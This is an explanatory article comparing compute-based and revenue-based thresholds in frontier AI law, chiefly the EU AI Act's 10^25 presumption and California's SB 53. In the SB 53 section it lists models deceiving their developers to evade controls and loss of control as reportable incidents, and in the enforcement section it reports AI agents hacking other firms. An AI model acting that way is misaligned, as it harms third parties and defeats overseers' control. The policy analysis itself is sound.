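# Revenue-based versus compute-based thresholds for frontier AI safety obligations

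## What does a threshold decide, and why is the choice disputed?

A threshold in AI regulation determines which developers or models a law covers. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have placed safety duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few people want a university group or a two-person startup to carry the same duties for a small model, so every such law needs a rule to separate the two. The European Union bases its threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, adds a test of the developer's annual revenue. New York first chose training cost, then adopted California's approach.

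*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice in 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity. The rule is necessarily crude because most risks rise gradually, so two nearly identical developers on either side of the threshold can have quite different duties. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help somebody carry out a devastating cyberattack, so lawmakers rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defends this practice on the grounds that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and explain, and that a company can predict whether the law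 will apply to it.

Any proxy for risk will misclassify some developers, either burdening those whose models pose little risk (false positives) or leaving dangerous ones with too little scrutiny, or none (false negatives). Much of the argument over thresholds is about which kind of mistake lawmakers should be more willing to accept.

### The kinds of measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates into four groups, each with a precedent in another field of law.

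| Kind of measure | What an AI law would look at | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, number of staff | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records |
| Cost | Training compute, money spent on training | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
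| Model | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of users | The EU gives extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, belongs to the cost group because it is a resource the developer spends. It is also specific to each model, and laws treat it that way, so a developer with five models has five compute figures. Revenue is a single figure for a whole company, and most of it may come from products unrelated to AI.

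The measures also differ in when the figure becomes available. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for the chips. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release, which is too late for a duty that concerns training. California's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company knows in advance whether it meets the test, but the figure predates the new model. Some measures are also easier for outsiders to check than others. A data centre operator may be able to confirm how much compute a customer used. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, even the developer may not know how many people use it.

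Bommasani and colleagues are wary of thresholds based on company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small by a conventional measure such as head count, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model. The same measures could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying AI out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument that regulators should instead focus on the large companies at the forefront of development. It reasons that risk also depends on the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, so a rule about the model's own characteristics may soon go out of date. The two positions are closer than they look, because Bommasani and colleagues object to customary measures of business size, and a company-level test designed around AI work would avoid much of that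 objection.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. The paper's example is the NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, about a thousand A100s would take a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and about ten thousand would take a year to perform 10^26, California's threshold. Real training runs need more chips because no chip works at its peak speed all the time.

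Outsiders can estimate the total without seeing the chips. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations training needs per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

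Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's.

DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, requires an extra step because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so the calculation should count only those, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, does in its own estimates. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third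 of the EU's figure. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek reports that a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. NVIDIA lists its release date as April 23, 2026. The formula gives about 9.4 × 10^24, only about 6 percent below 10^25. This is a minimum, because the token count is a minimum and the estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages in which a developer refines the model's behaviour.

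Whether those later stages count is both a legal and a technical question. Heim and Koessler would exclude them. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run, and the largest ordinary case they knew of took 14 percent. They also note that developers fine-tune the same model many times. But the recitals of the EU's AI Act count activities that improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The choice could decide whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the threshold. It has also become more important since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, as an increasingly important source of ability.

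### Finding the danger and sparing the small

Thresholds serve two purposes: sparing small businesses from burdensome rules and applying stricter rules to businesses that pose greater danger. US wage law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping because paperwork weighs heavily on them. US banking law requires closer supervision of banks with $250 billion or more in assets because the failure of such a bank could damage the whole financial system. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to settle the purpose first and then choose a measure that fits it. Lawmakers who want to protect startups might use revenue or head count, while those who want to prevent misuse might use tests of what a model can do.

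For a time, training compute seemed to serve both purposes. Heim and Koessler argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, and also more expensive, so a compute threshold can catch risky models while exempting developers of modest means. They recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and the California group reaches much the same view. Newsom had questioned the use of compute in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and asked whether a law should look at cost and computation or at a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that compute thresholds were the best available way to limit the burden of regulation.

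In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) counter that a costly AI product does not indicate a large company. Small teams raise large sums because they must spend heavily on training to compete. Costs are also hard to assign when one company trains a base model and another refines it. They estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. They favor revenue thresholds because revenue arrives later, once a company has customers and can pay lawyers and auditors.

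The firm has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but its argument about who can afford to comply is reasonable. The argument is much weaker as a way to identify which models could cause harm. Appenzeller and Perault complain that compute and cost are proxies for the harms a law should prevent, but a company's revenue is an even less direct proxy and doesn't indicate what its model can do. The level of a threshold also matters as much as what it measures. They cite a Colorado proposal with a $5 million revenue threshold, which they think would cover many startups, and a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, 20,000 times higher.

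### Compute and revenue, or compute or revenue

A law can use both measures, and its reach then depends on whether it joins them with "and" or "or." The table shows whom each version would cover, using California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue above $500 million** | Covered under "and" and under "or" | Covered under "or" only |
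| **Revenue of $500 million or less** | Covered under "or" only | Not covered |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 developers pass the compute test, 5,000 companies pass the revenue test, and 8 pass both. A "compute and revenue" rule would cover only those 8, while a "compute or revenue" rule would cover 12 + 5,000 − 8 = 5,004, nearly all of them businesses such as supermarkets and airlines that have never trained a large model. A sensible law would therefore not join these two measures with "or". An "or" rule works better when each measure indicates danger by itself. The EU comes close to such a rule, since its regulator can also consider a model's test results or number of business users when the model falls below the compute threshold.

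SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The compute threshold is meant to identify potentially dangerous models, and the revenue threshold is meant to exempt companies with little money. When these purposes conflict, as with a poor company that has trained a very capable model, the company is exempt from those duties. Requiring both also makes the duties easier to avoid, because a company only has to stay under one threshold. Brookings, another think tank, reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

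### The ladder-pulling charge

Several leading AI companies have asked for regulation, and critics accuse them of ladder-pulling, which means supporting safety rules because the rules burden smaller rivals more. The critics reason that a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A hypothetical compliance programme that costs $2 million a year is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. The Sun Journal reported in 2023, in the week after President Biden's executive order on AI, that venture capitalists, heads of midsize software companies and supporters of open-source software were making the accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO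 defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

The strength of the charge depends partly on the measure. A compute threshold applies to a small rival as soon as it trains a large enough model, and a fixed threshold covers more small developers each year. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that less well-resourced developers will reach a given threshold as chips and training methods improve. Sacks raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that set a compute threshold of 10^25. He said the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

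A revenue exemption weakens the core of the charge, because a law cannot directly raise the costs of a company it does not bind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used this argument in October 2025, when he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption to protect startups. But the exemption covers any company with low revenue, and a well-funded developer can train a very capable model before it has sold anything.

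## How does the European Union's 10^25 presumption work?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and has no equivalent of California's revenue exemption. For general-purpose models, it binds the "provider", meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the full definition. A provider can be a company, a public authority or a single person, in any country, and can charge for the model or give it away. Every provider has some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk", which are identified mainly by training compute, have heavier duties.

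### From the threshold to the duties

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure directly, Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The legal test is therefore capability, but the presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider of a model above 10^25, who must show that it falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission has to make the case for including a model below the threshold.

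The Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, one hundredth of the 10^25 threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even above 10^23. The provider of a general-purpose model between 10^23 and 10^25 usually has only the basic duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the run begins. The notice can therefore be due before the model exists. It should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is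 below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over it.

Along with the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The guidelines recommend evidence such as benchmark results (or forecasts, if training is unfinished), the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists. The duties continue to apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

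This right of rebuttal becomes more useful as AI advances, because the standard for "the most advanced models" rises. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique of these definitions from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. A new model at 1.1 × 10^25 would have used at most about a ninth of Grok 3's compute. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the new model's provider would have a reasonable case. But a small company would have to assemble the evidence while carrying out all the duties, so the rebuttal offers little relief at the start, when the company may need it most.

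The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the opening ones: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, which the Commission may also infer from training cost, training time or energy use. The remaining criteria, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are:

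- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The 10,000-user presumption concerns only the model's reach, so a popular model doesn't automatically have systemic risk. After such a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must offer new reasons. If the provider of a model above the threshold fails to give notice, the Commission can also designate the model itself and fine the provider.

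Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Outsiders can estimate a model's compute, but they cannot tell from it whether the provider notified the Commission or successfully rebutted the presumption.

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55, which contains the additional duties. A provider must:

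- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Open-source providers are normally exempt from some documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if their model has systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by proposing other adequate means for the Commission to assess. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Code narrows systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

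### What counts towards 10^25

Under the July 2025 guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. This working rule is based on the broad definition in the Act's explanatory notes, which appears on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Tests that do not improve the model |
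| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Research experiments that only taught the developers something |
| Generating synthetic training data that the provider keeps private | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training existing parameters that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model for use in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during post-training |

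If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Providers can calculate the total from parameters and tokens, as in the formula given earlier, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. The calculation assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or roughly 2,600 chips running for three months.

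The guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent. For a model near the threshold, an error within that margin could put the estimate on the wrong side. The earlier estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, could mean a true value anywhere from about 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. Adding Heim and Koessler's usual 1 percent for fine-tuning would leave the total just below the threshold, while adding 14 percent, their largest ordinary case, would raise it to 1.07 × 10^25.

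The exception for parent models creates a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with less compute. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, to write 2 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step adds 1.6 × 10^24. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on a total of 15 trillion tokens adds 2.7 × 10^24. The new model's total is 4.3 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, because the count excludes the parent's training. If the new model turned out to be highly capable, the Commission would have to use its power to designate it.

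A company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels, so most small businesses that build on a large model will stay outside the rules for providers. All of this is the Commission's interpretation. It will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

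### Where a provider's size matters

Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII contain no test of revenue, profit or number of staff. The closest criteria are user numbers and training cost, and cost counts only as an indicator of compute. A startup with no sales therefore has the same status as Google if it trains a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Revenue does affect the maximum fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives it as 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, so companies with lower turnover can be fined a larger share of it.

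| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |

These are ceilings, and Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so a small provider need not expect the maximum. The Act's general penalty rules protect small and medium-sized firms more explicitly by capping their fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Under a 3 percent cap, a small firm with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models separately, has no such provision.

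Other forms of leniency do not change who is covered. The guidelines offer "particular consideration" to providers that had not put a systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025, but this favours newcomers regardless of size or wealth. Providers can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, so any simpler terms it offers small firms could reduce their work without removing their duties. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows that the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of slightly larger "small mid-caps", but the amended Articles 51, 52 and 55 still make no distinction by size.

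The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named the French developer Mistral alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as a maker of models that the rules would cover. As an invented example, suppose a similar challenger has €100 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If every token passes through all the parameters, training takes 6 × 120 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.08 × 10^25 operations. At the H100 speed above, that is about 6.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

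The company could afford that training run, which would exceed the threshold by 8 percent and give the company the same four additional duties as the largest American developers. California's law would not apply to the company, because the model is far below 10^26 operations and the revenue is well under $500 million. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, trained on the same data, would need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations and would not trigger the EU presumption. Under a pure compute threshold, two equally poor companies can therefore face different duties because of an engineering choice.

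### The dispute over the number

In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that systemic-risk models came from "a handful of companies", but that this could change. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news report from February 2025, listed more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the compute threshold.

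In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already provided for rebuttal, and the guidelines had explained the procedure earlier that month.

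Someone can support revising the threshold without wanting to raise it. Recital 111 calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and these improvements can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger. Cheaper computation lets leading developers train on a larger scale, and a law meant to cover only the most advanced models would need a higher threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. The French and German concern for local firms is a separate reason, which Article 51 does not list among the grounds for a change.

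The AI Act lets the Commission change the figure itself, through a delegated act. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), announced six expert studies on classifying models, including one on training compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross 10^25 in the following months.

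The official text of the AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December 2026. While it stays there, the provider of each additional model above it must either comply in full or submit an individual rebuttal, which the Commission's staff must examine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market had two more years to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. If those fail, the Commission can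 demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. Evaluators can demand access to a model's parameters and source code, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

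The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

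Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so high training compute alone does not bring a model under it. However, the guidelines treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example when a company depends on the model to provide a service to others. Both companies are among the largest AI developers, so their cases will provide little evidence of how strictly the Commission would treat a provider with hardly any revenue and a model just above 10^25.

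## Why did California add a revenue test to its compute test?

California's legislators added a revenue test to spare startups. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a large one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A developer with a very large model and hardly any sales therefore falls into California's lower tier, while the EU gives it the same duties as Google.

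California's statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the compute total, but does not mention synthetic training data. The EU left the question of what counts to recitals and guidelines. A company that adds a little fine-tuning to another developer's frontier model is probably not covered by the California law, which defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

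### What each tier must do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
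| Models in use inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
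| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The framework is the heaviest of these duties. In it, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The statute sets no standard for what the framework must promise, but the developer must follow it. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

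The lower tier's report contains nothing about danger. A startup could fill in all seven items without having run a single safety test. The state would learn of a risk from such a company mainly through incident reports and whistleblowers, and the statute defines incidents narrowly. There are four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
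- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July 2025 draft counted theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. Legislators narrowed this in September, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Under the enacted law, neither startups nor large developers have to report such a theft until somebody is killed or injured.

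The whistleblower rules reach somewhat further, protecting safety staff who report a danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10^26. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made this point at a hearing on 11 September 2025, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). But the employer must still be a frontier developer, so staff at a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 have only the protection of California's general whistleblower law.

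### Only large developers face the civil penalty

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers and covers four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own framework. Smaller frontier developers can commit the first three violations too, but they face no civil penalty under the statute.

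The drafting history may explain the gap. In July the bill had a single tier, so a penalty on "large developers" applied to every developer with duties under it. Legislators added the lower tier in September and kept the penalty only for the upper one. They may have left the lower tier out deliberately, since the aim was to reduce the burden on startups, but the committee analysis from that month gives no reason.

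Smaller developers still face some legal risk. An employee of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation, and the court can issue an injunction and award legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, so a prosecutor might try a more general statute. But although smaller developers must provide the basic report and the incident report, SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't. The revenue test therefore determines whom the state can fine under SB 53 as well as who must write a framework.

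The penalties are modest even for large developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of that for one violation.

### How the revenue test entered the bill

SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The first $100 million figure in SB 53 was for revenue, not training cost. The two are easy to confuse. In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a trade association, objected to a $100 million "compute cost threshold" in SB 53, but the bill had no such threshold.

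Wiener's text of 8 July 2025 had only a compute test. It included a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only highly resourced developers, who were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The enacted law omits this finding, and legislators would not have needed a revenue test if they had been sure of it.

An amendment at a committee hearing on 16 July added the $100 million revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for that hearing, sets out the amendment, to which Wiener had agreed. The committee cited the finding by Bommasani and colleagues that compute alone is an imperfect way to set a law's scope, and it also wanted to keep undue burdens off smaller startups. The finding supports the amendment only weakly, because Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against customary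 measures of company size. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener also gave the concern about startups as a reason and said that he had worked out the amendment with the committee.

The committee took the figure from Anthropic. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which the company published that month, suggested a threshold of either about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. It offered both figures as examples and invited startups to comment. California adopted the revenue figure but left out the spending figure, which could have identified a company that spends heavily before it sells anything.

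Legislators had amended the bill again by 5 September. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the 11 September hearing, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, exempted models below the compute threshold from the main duties, and ended the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. They also dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

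The higher revenue threshold looks like a simple loosening, but the same amendments created the lower tier. The combined effect on a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 depends on its revenue:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Text of 8 July | After the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
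| Over $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

Developers in the middle row gained most from the September changes. The smallest ones acquired duties that the July amendments would have spared them.

Removing models below the compute threshold from the bill helped large developers. The July text had required a large developer's safety plan to cover all its general-purpose models or explain why it left some out. The enacted framework covers only models above 10^26 operations, so a large developer can leave out a smaller model, even one distilled from its most capable system.

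The record only partly shows who asked for which changes. In a July letter, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the Attorney General's power over the bill's scope, arguing that such decisions belong to the Legislature and that an office without expertise in the subject should not make them unchecked. The coalition also complained that the bill did not define a "frontier" model and covered too many large models, which may have prompted the narrower coverage.

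Nobody has publicly said they proposed the $500 million figure. The coalition's letters do not explain it, because the coalition opposed using company size at all. Adam Billen of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the paper asked who was responsible for individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

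### The argument at the final hearing

On 11 September, Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, objected that people with bad intentions might run companies with less than $500 million in revenue and so stay "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, because startups lack the resources. He added that few laboratories train models with 10^26 operations, because doing so is very expensive, and that smaller developers would still have some duties. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said the whistleblower rules would also help bring dangers to light.

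Wiener's point about resources supports the revenue test. His point about expense supports the compute test instead, since a company that cannot afford such a training run never becomes a frontier developer. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models", but the revenue test affects only companies that have already trained such a model or have started to. The remaining argument for the revenue test is that some of these companies cannot afford to meet the full duties.

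The Chamber of Commerce and its allies criticised the exemption on safety grounds. In their September letter, they cited DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a risky model, and asked for a law based on a model's risk. These groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, so they had a reason to stress its faults, but the Legislature accepted much of their argument. It found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

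The exemption mattered little at first. The San Francisco Public Press named only five companies that the thresholds would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

### How to count the $500 million

Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that loses money can still be a large frontier developer. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a startup that raises $2 billion from investors and sells $20 million of services has gross revenue of $20 million.

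The statute does not define gross revenue or limit it to AI sales or to sales in California or the United States. The natural reading is that all of a company's revenue worldwide counts. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would therefore enter the upper tier as soon as it began to train a frontier model. The developer's home country does not matter either, since Wiener told the hearing that doing business in California triggers the law.

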